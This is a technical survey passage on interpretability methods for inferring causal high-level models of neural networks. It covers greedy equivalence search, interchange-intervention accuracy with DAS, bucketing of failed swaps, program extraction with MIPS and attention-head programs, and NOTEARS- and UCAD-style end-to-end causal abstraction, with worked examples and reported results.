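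Researchers in causal discovery have used discrete search for decades to infer causal graphs from tables of measurements, but their methods do not transfer directly to neural networks.

### How many candidate models there are

The simplest search would test every model. With three labelled variables, each of the three pairs can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs. Two of these are cycles, which causal discovery usually excludes, leaving 25 acyclic graphs. The number rises steeply with each further variable.

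As an illustration, the last column of this table converts the counts into computing time, using the 1.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor (GPU) that Wu and colleagues reported for each alignment run with Boundless DAS.

| Variables | Acyclic graphs | GPU-hours to test them all at one site |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | about 38 |
| 4 | 543 | about 815 |
| 5 | 29,281 | about 43,900 |

On a single GPU, 815 hours is 34 days and 43,900 hours is five years. These estimates assume one run per graph, at one layer and token, on a network the size of Alpaca, with the mechanisms already chosen. Wu and colleagues tested only four candidates, but they did so across many layers, tokens and control conditions, which took 16 GPUs about two weeks.

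Many of the 543 graphs would make no sense as models of a network. Suppose the four variables are two inputs, an intermediate variable M and an output O. No arrow can enter an input or leave the output, so only five arrows are possible, which gives 32 graphs.

The choice of mechanisms multiplies the number of candidates again. A Boolean variable with two Boolean parents has a rule that assigns true or false to each of the four combinations of the parents' values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. With three parents there are 2⁸ = 256. In the example with four variables, M can follow any of 16 rules and O any of 256, which makes 4,096 models.

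For any given task, 256 of those models return the right output on every input. The task fixes O's rule only for the four combinations of inputs and M that arise in ordinary use and leaves the other four open, so each of M's 16 possible rules can be paired with 16 rules for O that solve the task. Only interventions on M can distinguish the 256 models.

Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi note in *Tree Search in DAG Space with Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Causal Discovery* (2023) that finding the best-scoring acyclic graph is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Practical searches therefore rely on heuristics, rules for choosing the few candidates to score next.

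### How greedy equivalence search works

Greedy equivalence search (GES) is one of the best-known heuristics in causal discovery. It takes a table with one column per variable and one row per observation, and returns a set of causal graphs.

The search returns a set of graphs because several graphs often fit the same observations equally well. For example, A → B → C and A ← B ← C both imply that A and C are independent given B. Graphs that imply exactly the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. The 25 graphs on three variables fall into 11 such classes, and each state of the search is one class.

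*Learning Equivalence Classes of Bayesian-Network Structures* (Chickering, 2002) explains why it can be a mistake to search through single graphs rather than equivalence classes. The search wastes time scoring equivalent graphs separately, and its path depends on arbitrary choices between them. Suppose the true graph is X → Z ← Y and the search begins by linking X and Z. The graphs X → Z and Z → X have the same score. Adding an arrow from Y to Z turns the first into the true graph, but no single addition or reversal does this for the second. Searching through classes avoids this problem but does not shrink the search much, because there are only about 3.7 times as many graphs as classes for ten or more variables.

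GES has two kinds of move, insertion and deletion. In an insertion, it picks a graph from the current class, adds an arrow, and moves to the class of the resulting graph. A deletion works the same way but removes an arrow.

A score decides between the moves. Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, describe a common choice, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$S(G; D) = \log p_{\hat\theta}(D; G) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\log n \cdot |\hat\theta|$$

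The first term is the log-probability of the data D under graph G, with the parameters θ̂ that fit the data best. The second term is a penalty for complexity, in which n is the number of observations, |θ̂| is the number of parameters (usually one per arrow), and α is a weight, usually 1. With these usual values and 10,000 observations, an extra arrow improves the score only if it raises the log-probability of the data by more than about 4.6. Without the penalty, an extra arrow would never lower the score, and the search would tend to link every variable to every other.

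The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with the graph that has no arrows.
2. Score every possible insertion and make the one that raises the score most.
3. Repeat step 2 until no insertion raises the score.
4. Score every possible deletion and make the one that raises the score most.
5. Repeat step 4 until no deletion raises the score, then stop.

Some versions add a third phase, which reverses arrows.

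For example, suppose a table lists a, b, c, S and O for many runs of the task (a + b) × c, with a little noise in S and O. An early insertion might link a directly to O because the two are correlated. Once the search has also linked a to S and S to O, the direct arrow is redundant, and the deletion phase can remove it. The search can also recover the direction of the arrows between S and its inputs, which must point into S because a and b are independent of each other but both related to S.

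#### What the guarantee requires

With unlimited data, GES is certain to return the right class if certain assumptions hold. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, set them out:

- There are no hidden confounders, meaning that no variable missing from the table affects two or more of those in it.
- The data show every independence that the true graph implies (the Markov condition) and no others (faithfulness).
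- The score is locally consistent. With enough data, it rises when a new arrow captures a dependence that the existing parents leave unexplained, and falls when the arrow captures nothing new.

BIC meets the last condition for some common types of data, such as variables with linear relationships and Gaussian noise.

A search that only moves uphill can stop at a local optimum, a state that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best overall. *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search* (Chickering, 2002) proves a theorem that ensures GES avoids this in the limit of unlimited data. When the insertion phase ends, the graph can represent the data correctly but may have too many arrows. By the theorem, a path of single-arrow changes connects this graph to the true one, and every graph on the path can also represent the data. Each deletion along the path removes an unnecessary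 parameter and so raises the score. The deletion phase therefore always has an improving move until it reaches the true class.

### Where greedy search goes wrong

The guarantee does not hold for real data, which are finite. Nazaret and Blei tested GES on simulated data with known graphs of up to 100 variables to find out whether its errors came from the score or from the search. The true graph consistently scored higher than the graph that GES returned, so the errors came from the search, which had stopped at a local optimum. GES had also added too many arrows, especially where the true graph was dense, and its deletion phase had not removed them.

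Nazaret and Blei's alternative, XGES, makes any deletion that improves the score before it tries an insertion. When no move improves the score, it deletes one arrow anyway, continues the search without letting that arrow be reinserted, and keeps the result if the final score is higher. They found that XGES was more accurate than GES in every simulation and about ten times faster.

Ejaz and Bareinboim attribute some of the surplus arrows to always taking the best-scoring step. In 31 of 100 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 observations of the same four variables, an arrow between two variables with no direct link scored higher than a correct arrow. They also proved that, with unlimited data, GES reaches the right class even if it takes any improving step instead of the best one. Their version therefore skips a pair of variables as soon as one way of linking them lowers the score. It ran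 up to ten times faster than GES and cut structural errors by up to half.

Ejaz and Bareinboim also let the user supply a starting graph, or lists of required and forbidden arrows, which the search can correct if the data contradict them. The search could therefore start from a graph proposed by a person or a language model, even if that graph is wrong.

The search can also be slow, because the number of neighbouring states can grow exponentially with the number of variables when a graph is dense. *Selective Greedy Equivalence Search* (Chickering and Meek, 2016) restricts the moves so that the search needs only a polynomial number of score evaluations, and it keeps the guarantee for unlimited data.

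#### Looking more than one step ahead

Greedy search also misses arrows that are useful only in combination. Darvariu and colleagues call this the horizon effect. In the first DAS experiment, for example, the network has to answer true when two equality variables agree with each other. Suppose each equality holds half the time, independently of the other. Then neither variable alone helps predict the answer, so adding either arrow alone doesn't raise the score, and a greedy search stops before adding both arrows, which together would explain the answer completely. The faithfulness assumption rules out this case, but logical tasks produce it easily.

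Darvariu and colleagues use tree search. Their algorithm also builds a graph one arrow at a time, but before adding each one it simulates many ways of completing the graph and scores the results. It did better than greedy search in every setting they tested and handled graphs of up to 50 variables.

Order-based methods reduce the number of candidates by first ordering the variables so that causes come before effects. With five variables, a fixed order allows ten possible arrows and therefore 1,024 graphs, compared with 29,281 without an order. However, if the order is wrong, the best graph that fits it will be wrong too.

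### What changes when the search is for a model of a network

Discrete search is attractive for an analyst who wants a readable model of a network. Every state of the search is a complete model, so the analyst can see which change raised the score. The score does not need a gradient, so it can be anything a computer can calculate, such as IIA or the length of a program. The search can also enforce constraints exactly, so that a forbidden arrow never appears and cycles are excluded altogether. The order of the network's layers would supply some of these constraints, since a variable in layer 10 cannot feed one in layer 5.

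However, the guarantee for GES does not apply here. In our arithmetic example, a, b and c determine O because there is no noise. Once we know them, S gives no further information about O, so S and O are conditionally independent in the data, although the true graph does not imply this. This violates faithfulness, as normally happens in a trained network, where the input determines every activation. Interventions can avoid this problem, because a swap can give S a value that the base's own a and b would not produce. A search through high-level models would therefore need a score based on interventions, such as IIA with a penalty for complexity.

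Such a score takes much more computation than BIC. The BIC of a graph is a sum with one term for each variable, so adding an arrow into O changes only O's term. IIA compares final outputs, and a new rule anywhere in the high-level model can change the outputs that model predicts. DAS then has to learn a new alignment. A greedy search for a graph of four arrows on five variables would try at most 20 arrows in each of five rounds. At 1.5 hours per candidate, that is at most 150 GPU-hours, before counting deletions or alternative mechanisms. This is far less than 43,900 GPU-hours, but still a long time for one small model at one site.

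The most basic obstacle is that the search can only connect variables somebody has already named. GES could find the arrows around S because the table had a column for S. An analyst who knew that the network computed a + b would already have much of the answer. Two lines of work try to get the variables from the network itself, one by looking for them in the pattern of failed swaps and the other by extracting a program.

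### Using failed swaps to find missing variables

In May 2026, Li and colleagues published a method for improving a high-level model that is only partly right. The method separates the inputs on which the model works from those on which it fails, rather than reporting one IIA for all inputs. It then looks for what distinguishes the two groups, and uses this to suggest a new variable. Pîslar and colleagues had also divided inputs into groups, but to assign an existing model to each group.

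The method has four steps:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment for one variable, using DAS or a similar method. The useful case is a middling IIA, well above chance but far from perfect.
3. Try every pair of inputs and divide the inputs into groups, or buckets, according to which swaps succeed.
4. Train a classifier to predict the bucket of a new input from features of that input.

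The third step builds what Li and colleagues call an interchangeability graph. Unlike a causal graph, it has inputs as its points, and a line joins two inputs if swapping between them gives the predicted output in both directions. If the high-level model were perfect, every point would be joined to every other. When the model works for only some inputs, those inputs form a clique, a set of points all joined to one another.

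Finding the largest clique is also NP-hard, and a single failed swap can break up a clique. The method therefore looks for near-cliques, in which at least 98% of the possible lines are present. In a group of 100 inputs, up to 99 of the 4,950 pairs may fail. A greedy search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines in turn, and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group densest, as long as the density stays at or above 98%. The largest group found becomes a bucket. The algorithm removes it and can repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end form the last bucket.

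#### From one variable to a full model in a toy task

Li and colleagues first tried the method on a logic task with a known answer. The input is six tokens, t₀ to t₅, and the correct output is built up as follows:

- o₁ is true if t₂ and t₄ differ.
- o₂ is true if t₀ and t₅ differ.
- o₃ is true if t₁ and t₃ are the same.
- o₄ is true if o₁ and o₂ are both true.
- o₅, the output, is true if o₄ or o₃ is true.

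GPT-2 small, trained on inputs and outputs alone, reached 99.7% accuracy. It could have learned a different calculation with the same results, such as checking whether both "o₁ or o₃" and "o₂ or o₃" are true. The aim was to find out which calculation it used.

The starting model deliberately contained only the output variable, o₅. DAS located o₅ almost perfectly at the last token, as expected, because the network must have its answer ready by then. It also found an earlier site, at token position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. Pairwise swaps at this site produced two buckets, one in which o₄ was always false and one in which it was always true.

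This pattern makes sense if the site carries o₃ rather than the whole answer. Suppose o₃ is false in both inputs, and o₄ is true in the base and false in the source. Under the hypothesis, the swap transfers the source's whole answer, so the output should become false. If the swap transfers only o₃, the base's o₄ is unchanged and the output stays true, so the swap fails. When o₄ is false in both inputs, the answer depends only on o₃, so transferring o₃ has the same effect as transferring the answer. When o₄ is true in both, the answer is true whatever the swap does.

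We can check this against the score. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each true half the time, o₄ is true a quarter of the time. Two random inputs then have the same o₄ in 62.5% of cases, and all of those swaps succeed. When o₄ differs, the swap succeeds only if the source's o₃ is true, which adds half of the remaining 37.5%. The expected score is therefore about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A separate search for o₃ also found it at this site.

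The buckets therefore suggested splitting the output into o₄ and o₃, so Li and colleagues added o₄ to the high-level model and repeated the procedure. DAS found o₄ almost perfectly at position 81 in layer 7, and more weakly at position 78 in layer 5. Swaps at the weaker site again produced two buckets, one of which contained only inputs with a false o₁. This suggested splitting o₄ into o₁ and o₂, which completed the model. Li and colleagues concluded that the network computes "o₁ and o₂" before combining the result with o₃, and does not use the alternative calculation.

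This is the clearest case so far of a search that turns a middling IIA into a better hypothesis.

#### Two tests on language models

The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt contains ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled the cup?" The high-level model has one variable, the position (first to tenth) of the sentence that answers the question. The network answered more than 98% of the prompts correctly.

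Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had found that this explanation works well for sentences near the beginning and end of the list but poorly for those in the middle. Li and colleagues recovered the same pattern from pairwise swaps at layer 15, where only 24% of pairs were interchangeable. One bucket held mostly prompts about the first three sentences or the last, and the other held mostly prompts about the six in between.

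They then trained two classifiers to pick out new prompts on which the explanation should hold. One used the sentence's position, and the other used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a short list of active features.

| Prompts selected | Swaps that succeed (IIA) | Pairs that succeed in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| By sentence position | 90% | 81% |
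| By sparse-autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

The classifiers confirm that the boundary between the buckets also applies to new prompts. The method showed where the positional explanation stops working, but it did not provide a model of what the network does instead in the middle sentences.

The third experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-8B stores a city's language separately from its other attributes, such as country, continent and time zone. The prompts were of the form "People in Paris speak". The team used a variant of DAS that searches for a subspace where swaps change the language without affecting the other attributes. IIA on new prompts was only 14.3%, and only about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. The swaps produced three buckets of cities. One was mostly English-speaking and another mostly Spanish-speaking, each with an IIA of about 98%. The third contained all other cities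 and had a very low IIA. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace distinguishes a few large groups of languages and does not represent language in general. The 98% is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a subspace with no effect on the output would pass a swap between two English-speaking cities, where the answer should stay "English". Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that a subspace represents language, and most of those failed.

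#### How much a person still has to interpret

The abstract of *Bucketing the Good Apples* describes the toy result as recovering a hypothesis "from scratch". The network was trained only on inputs and outputs, but the analysts chose the task, the first variable and the imperfect site to examine. They also had to recognise that "o₁ and o₂" separated the buckets, and write this as a rule for a new variable.

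One of the two classifiers in the toy task received the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃ as labelled features, so its description of the buckets could hardly have used other terms. Somebody studying an unfamiliar network would not have these labels, because the search is meant to find those variables.

The classifier that used sparse-autoencoder features did not need the labels, and it largely agreed with the one that did. However, a person has to work out what its features mean. In the experiment on cities, the most important features were only loosely related to the languages, and the pattern was much easier to see by reading the lists of cities in each bucket. For a task that nobody understands, the analyst would have to find what the inputs in a long list have in common without knowing what to look for. A language model might help, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

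They describe the method as a structured program search within a chosen task and note that most of their hypotheses had a single variable. With several variables, small errors in each alignment could add up and leave no large bucket to find.

#### What it costs to test every pair

N inputs require N(N − 1) swaps, because each pair needs one in each direction. The experiment with ten sentences used 512 prompts, which required 261,632 swaps. Doubling the prompts to 1,024 would require about a million swaps, and 10,000 prompts would require about 100 million.

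By comparison, Wu and colleagues trained each Boundless DAS alignment with three passes over 20,000 examples, or 60,000 swaps in total. One interchangeability graph on 512 prompts needs more than four times as many swaps, although each takes less compute because it involves no gradient calculation. The analyst has to repeat the swaps for every variable and site of interest. This is manageable for a few hundred short prompts, but when inputs are as varied as ordinary text, a few hundred examples might not include the distinction that matters.

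### Extracting programs from trained networks

A program also specifies variables and rules for computing them, so a program that reproduces a network's calculation could serve as a high-level model. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, an early system that automatically turns small networks into Python code.

MIPS works with recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state, a set of numbers, from each step to the next. It has four stages:

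1. Train networks of different sizes on the task, and look for the smallest one that makes no mistakes.
2. Simplify the weights by changes that leave the network's behaviour the same.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters, and assign each cluster a combination of bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for the shortest formulas that reproduce how the hidden state changes and how it determines the output.

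In the third stage, MIPS finds the variables. Suppose a hidden unit takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1, 2, 4 and 5.

When Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is the number of combinations of two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. In that program, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry, which is 1 if at least two of the current digits and the previous carry are 1. The network had learned the method taught in schools, and MIPS found the carry without anyone specifying it in advance. The team also proved formally that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly.

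Simplification in the second stage can determine whether a person can read the resulting program. For a network that adds the last five numbers in a list, the program without simplification stores five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates them by adding and subtracting one another. With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them. Both programs behave identically, but only the second would be useful as a high-level model.

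MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given example inputs and outputs, but failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and Michaud and colleagues cautioned that their benchmark could not show MIPS to be better than language models in general. The more lasting contribution of MIPS is to show that intermediate variables can come from the network's own states.

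The benchmark favoured MIPS because it contained only simple tasks on lists of whole numbers, and the team discarded any task that their networks did not learn perfectly. MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy to form clean clusters, and when a network used continuous quantities, as it did to find the most frequent number in a list. In the labelling step, the number of possible labellings also grows rapidly, from 24 for two bits to 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

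#### Programs for the parts of a language model

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) developed a successor to this approach for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, they looked for programs that imitate attention heads, the components that determine how much each word in a text draws on each of the others. Each head computes a table of weights, one for each pair of words.

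The team summarised each head's weights on sample stories and gave the summary to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote Python functions to predict the weights from the text alone. They scored each function by its overlap with the real weights:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, \hat{A}) = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

A is the head's table and Â is the program's. For example, if a head gives three words the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program gives all the weight to the first word, the score is 0.7 / 1.3, or about 0.54. Claude then saw where its best function had done well and badly, and had one chance to revise it.

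The search produced fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for the 1,664 heads of four networks and cost about $150. The best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% in Llama-3B. The fit was poorer for BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words.

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the one Claude had written for that head. Choosing from the whole library raised the average score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. The language model was therefore more useful as a source of varied candidates than as an interpreter of individual heads. Scoring every candidate against every head took little compute because it required no new alignment.

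The team also replaced heads with their programs, starting with the best fits, because a good overlap does not prove that a program captures what a head contributes to the network. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a network predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. Programs from the wrong category raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5–10% of the heads.

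The programs had a less consistent advantage over switching the same heads off. In GPT-2 and Llama, they preserved perplexity better at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or switched off. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to heads that put most of their weight on the first word of the text and contribute little. On question-answering tests, the two methods gave nearly the same results until they were applied to about half the heads in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The programs for heads that could be switched off with so little effect may describe those heads accurately, but they explain little about how the network finds its answers.

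Hayes and colleagues worked with far larger networks than MIPS could handle, but explained much less of each one. Their programs predict which words a head draws on, but not what information the head passes on or how later layers use it. A high-level model of a task would have to combine many such components and identify the quantities that pass between them. Hayes and colleagues did not attempt that further search.

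## The view that the model should be learned by end-to-end optimisation

End-to-end optimisation, the other approach suggested on Stanford's page, represents the causal model's arrows and mechanisms as adjustable numbers and trains them together by gradient descent. Each training step can adjust every arrow at once, whereas a greedy search over 100 variables, with 9,900 possible arrows, has to score thousands of insertions before it makes its first change.

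Researchers in causal discovery have trained graphs by end-to-end optimisation since 2018. For a neural network, the method must also produce the variables, and the most direct attempt at this dates from June 2026.

### How a graph becomes trainable

An arrow is either present or absent, so it has to become a continuous quantity, as the size of the subspace did in Boundless DAS. The usual solution is to give each possible arrow a real-valued weight, with zero meaning no arrow. *Learning Discrete Directed Acyclic Graphs via Backpropagation* (Wren, Minervini and colleagues, 2022) traces the spread of this approach to NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018 for variables with linear relationships.

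NOTEARS predicts each variable as a weighted sum of the others. If X is a table with n rows and d columns, and W_ij is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_W \; \frac{1}{2n}\lVert X - XW\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(W)=0$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes weights towards zero if they contribute little, much as the BIC penalises extra arrows. The condition h(W) = 0 excludes cycles.

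Without that condition, cycles would be common. Suppose two variables each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Each helps to predict the other, so the prediction error is lowest when there are arrows in both directions, each with a weight of 0.8. A discrete search can simply refuse to add the second arrow. Gradient descent instead needs a number that measures how far a graph is from being acyclic and falls smoothly to zero as the cycles disappear. NOTEARS uses

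$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\,\exp(W \circ W) - d$$

W ∘ W is the matrix of squared weights. Squaring prevents positive and negative weights from cancelling out. If we call this matrix M, its exponential is I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! and so on, where I is the identity matrix. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The diagonal of M² represents paths that follow two arrows from a variable back to itself, the diagonal of M³ represents paths that follow three, and so on. An acyclic graph has no such paths, so only I contributes to the trace, which makes the trace d and h zero.

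For two variables, let a be the weight of the arrow from the first to the second and b the weight of the arrow back. Then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & a^2 \\ b^2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^2 = a^2b^2 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Odd powers of M have only zeros on the diagonal, so the even powers give

$$h = 2\left(1 + \frac{(ab)^2}{2!} + \frac{(ab)^4}{4!} + \dots\right) - 2 = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$$

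The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, equals 1 only at zero, so h is zero only if a or b is zero, meaning at least one arrow is absent. In the example with both weights at 0.8, h is about 0.42. Reducing b to 0.1 lowers h to about 0.006.

The slope of h determines which arrow is removed. It is 2a sinh(ab) with respect to b and 2b sinh(ab) with respect to a, so the penalty shrinks the weaker arrow more strongly. In our example the two weights are equal and both directions fit the data equally well. If the variances differ, the choice of arrow can depend on the variables' units.

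Near an acyclic graph, h is almost flat, so its gradient does little to remove the remaining cycles. Training therefore increases the penalty for cycles in stages, and the analyst removes any tiny weights left at the end. The acyclicity condition also makes the problem non-convex, so gradient descent can settle on a local optimum, and the method has no guarantee equivalent to the one for GES.

Wren and colleagues instead sample graphs in which each possible arrow is either present or absent. Each arrow has a score θ and appears with probability σ(θ/τ), where τ is a temperature, so an arrow with a score of zero appears in half the samples and one with a score of 2τ appears in 88%. The loss for each sampled graph combines its prediction error, its number of arrows and the square of h. Sampling has no useful gradient, so one version of the method passes the gradient back as if there were no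 sampling step. As training proceeds, the probabilities concentrate on one graph.

Like GES, these methods can only connect variables that already have a column in the table.

### Adding factors between the activations

Saulus and colleagues call their method UCAD, after the title of their paper. It adds a small number of unobserved variables, called factors, between the activations. Each factor condenses several activations into one value, and earlier activations affect later ones only through these factors.

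Lopez and colleagues introduced such factor graphs in 2022 to learn a causal graph over many measured variables, using the factors to simplify that graph. Saulus and colleagues instead treat the factors as the variables of a high-level model.

For example, suppose activations x1, x2 and x3 lie in one layer and x4, x5 and x6 in the next. Factor Z1 takes x1 and x2 as inputs and feeds x4 and x5. Factor Z2 takes x2 and x3 and feeds x5 and x6. The arrows between activations then follow from the arrows to and from the factors:

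$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{A} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{Q} \diamond \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{R^{\top}}$$

The rows of the adjacency matrix A stand for x1 to x3 and its columns for x4 to x6, with a 1 for each arrow. Q records which activations feed each factor, and R records which activations each factor feeds. The diamond is a Boolean product, which gives a 1 wherever at least one factor connects two activations. Two routes lead from x2 to x5, one through Z1 and one through Z2, but the entry is still 1. The Boolean rank of A is the smallest number of factors that can reproduce it, which here is 2.

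Now suppose x4 and x6 feed a third factor, Z3. Leaving out the activations gives the high-level graph, whose arrows are Z1 → Z3 and Z2 → Z3, and leaving out the factors gives the low-level graph.

This also shrinks the search, from 9,120 possible arrows between 96 activations to 288 pairs of an activation and one of three factors.

#### The anchor assumption

Different sets of factors can often produce the same matrix A. For instance, one could split a factor in two without visibly changing the activations. Saulus and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each factor has an in-anchor (an activation that feeds that factor and no other) and an out-anchor (an activation that depends on that factor and no other).

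In the example, x1 is an in-anchor of Z1 because it feeds only Z1, and x4 is an out-anchor of Z1. The anchors of Z2 are x3 and x6. Activations x2 and x5 are not anchors because both factors use them.

With anchors, the factors can be read directly from A. The row for x1, (1, 1, 0), lists exactly the activations that Z1 feeds. The column for x4 lists the activations that feed Z1. Nobody has to know the anchors in advance, because their rows and columns are minimal, meaning that no other non-zero row or column is a strict subset of them. The row for x2, (1, 1, 1), contains the row for x1, so x2 cannot be an in-anchor.

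Not every graph has anchors. For example, if x1 fed only x5 and x6, x2 fed only x4 and x6, and x3 fed only x4 and x5, no set of three factors would give every factor both kinds of anchor.

The assumption is weaker than the usual requirement that each activation belong to only one high-level variable, since most activations can be shared. But it still depends on individual neurons. In the network for logical conjunction that illustrated DAS, a rotation of 20 degrees mixed both variables in each hidden unit, so neither unit could be an anchor. UCAD's guarantee excludes such cases, which DAS was designed to handle.

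### What the theorems establish

Saulus and colleagues prove that, given the true factor graph and all its mechanisms, the model over the factors is an exact abstraction of the model over the activations for any distribution of inputs. The translation from activations to factors is just the rule that computes each factor.

Setting an activation by hand corresponds to changing part of a factor's rule. In the example, Z3 depends on Z1 through x4 and on Z2 through x6. If an analyst fixes x4 at some value, Z3 no longer responds to Z1 but still responds to Z2. To fix Z3 completely, the analyst must fix both x4 and x6.

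In practice nobody knows the factor graph, so Saulus and colleagues next examine whether data can determine it. Lopez and colleagues had shown that observations determine the graph over the activations if each factor has at least two parents and some standard assumptions hold, including faithfulness and the absence of hidden confounders. Saulus and colleagues add that, if every factor has anchors, this graph determines Q and R, except for the numbering of the factors.

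Knowing the arrows does not determine the factors' values. If a factor carries a + b, a model in which it carries 2(a + b) + 7 works equally well, provided that the later mechanisms reverse the change. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling of the values. Saulus and colleagues prove that only shifting and stretching remain possible if either the rules that compute the factors or the rules that compute activations from the factors are linear. This matters to a person who wants to read the model, because a sum is still recognisable after it is shifted and stretched but may not be after an arbitrary relabelling.

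#### Whether a trained network meets the assumptions

Besides the difficulty with the anchors, faithfulness fails for the same reason as with GES. If the table contains only hidden activations, the input also becomes an unmeasured common cause of all the activations in the first layer.

Dense wiring is a further problem. In an ordinary network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. This graph has a factorisation with anchors, but it is useless because it has just one factor between each pair of neighbouring layers, connecting all of one layer to all of the next. UCAD can find a more informative factorisation only by ignoring weak connections, and the uniqueness result then applies to a sparse approximation of the network rather than the network itself.

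One theorem covers approximations. If the learned mechanisms are not too steep, it puts an upper limit on the average gap between the two routes in the definition of abstraction, and this limit falls in proportion as the training objective improves. The limit can be loose because it grows with the steepness of the mechanisms and the length of the chains of factors. The theorem also does not rule out other factors that would fit.

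### How UCAD trains the graph and mechanisms together

The training objective is to predict each activation from the factors that feed it:

$$\max_{\Phi,\,\Theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \notin I} \log p_{\Theta}\big(x_j \mid \text{parents of } x_j \text{ in } G\big)\Big]$$

G is a graph sampled from the current arrow probabilities, which depend on Φ. Θ contains the parameters of the mechanisms, and I is the set of activations that the researchers fix in that run. The expectation is an average over sampled graphs, inputs and interventions. The graph must also be acyclic, have anchors for every factor and contain few arrows.

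One round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample a graph. For each activation and factor, there are three options: the activation feeds the factor, the factor feeds the activation, or there is no arrow.
2. Compute each factor from the activations that feed it, then predict the activations that it feeds.
3. Measure how probable the real activations are under these predictions, leaving out those set by hand.
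4. Measure how far the graph violates each constraint.
5. Adjust the arrow probabilities and mechanisms by gradient descent, and raise the cost of any constraint that the graph still violates.

The anchor constraint also needs a smooth form. Suppose an activation feeds one factor with probability 0.9, another with probability 0.1 and a third with probability 0. Its score as an in-anchor of the first is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0) = 0.81. Training requires each factor's in-anchor scores to add up to at least 0.99, and sets the same requirement for out-anchors.

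For data without layers, Saulus and colleagues tried several penalties on cycles, including the one from NOTEARS. They found the spectral radius, the size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue, to be the most stable. In the example with two variables, it is |ab|. When ab is 0.01, the spectral radius is 0.01 but h is only about 0.0001, so the spectral radius penalises weak cycles much more than h does.

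A neural network allows a much simpler constraint, because its layers already have an order. Every activation that feeds a factor must lie in an earlier layer than every activation that the factor feeds. The violation for factor k is

$$b_k = \sum_{l \,\ge\, l'} q_{k,l}\; r_{k,l'}$$

where q_{k,l} is the total weight of the arrows from layer l into the factor and r_{k,l'} is the total weight of its arrows into layer l'. Suppose a factor receives a weight of 2 from layer 1 and 0.3 from layer 2, and sends 0.5 to layer 2 and 4 to layer 3. The only forbidden combination is from layer 2 back to layer 2, so the violation is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Training can remove it by dropping either set of arrows. The cost of this calculation grows with the number of activations times the number of factors, whereas the matrix exponential over all activations grows with the cube of their number.

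### Results on artificial data

Saulus and colleagues first tested UCAD on data from random factor graphs, so that they knew the true factors. The graphs had 16, 64 or 128 variables and 3, 6 or 8 factors, and all had anchors. For each setting they generated five graphs and trained at least 60 models on each. Among the models that met the constraints, they kept the one that best predicted validation data.

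Their main measure pairs each learned factor with a true one and averages the strength of the correlations. Shifting or stretching a factor does not change the result, and a perfect score is 1.

| Rules that compute the factors | Rules that compute variables from factors | Settings | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 5 | 0.80–0.93 |
| Linear | Non-linear | 2 | 0.76–0.87 |
| Non-linear | Linear | 6 | 0.73–0.93 |
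| Non-linear | Non-linear | 2 | 0.62–0.64 |

The 13 settings with at least one linear set of rules averaged 0.83. Neither the number of variables nor the noise made a consistent difference. In one linear setting, training without interventions gave 0.83, compared with 0.81 when the data included them.

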